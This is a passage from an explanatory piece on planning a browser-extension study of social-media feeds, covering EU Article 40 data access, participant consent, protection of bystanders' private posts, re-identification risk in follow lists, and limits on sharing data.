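Article 40 would not suit the invented study because requests must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or public debate. Researchers outside Europe can apply, but not to study American polarization. A European version of the study could use exposure logs to check the extension's records and to cover phone use. The law doesn't let researchers change a feed, but they have asked for data from platforms' own experiments, which would provide randomised evidence without a new trial.

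### Consent, bystanders and sharing data

Before participants install the extension, the team should tell them that it records the posts they see and may reorder them, and that they can leave the study at any time. The team can explain the exact hypothesis afterwards, so that people don't adjust their answers to fit it. The consent form should also describe possible harm. In the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, hiding toxic posts was followed by more symptoms of anxiety and depression. The week 6 survey should therefore measure those symptoms, and the team should state in the plan what result would stop the study.

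Participants cannot consent for the people whose posts they see. If a friend writes about an illness from a private account, the extension could copy the post to the team's server. The extension should therefore skip private accounts and direct messages. The team can also run the classifier on its own server, so that no outside company receives the text. Deleting the text after labelling would protect bystanders further, but then nobody could relabel the posts if the classifier proved faulty. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the text and delete it on a date set in the plan.

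Replacing names with codes does not make follow lists anonymous, because someone who follows a village football club, a small employer and a particular school may still be easy to identify. The team can publish its code, prompt, plan and summary figures, but it should let other researchers use the linked records only in a secure environment.

Article 40 is stricter still. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to bar teams from sharing the data, which would make it hard for reviewers to check the findings. The communication researcher Damian Trilling points out in the European Research Council's *News beyond the echo chamber* (2025) that this conflicts with funders' growing demand for open data. Reviewers could run the team's code on invented records with the same structure, which would reveal mistakes in the code but not in the data.
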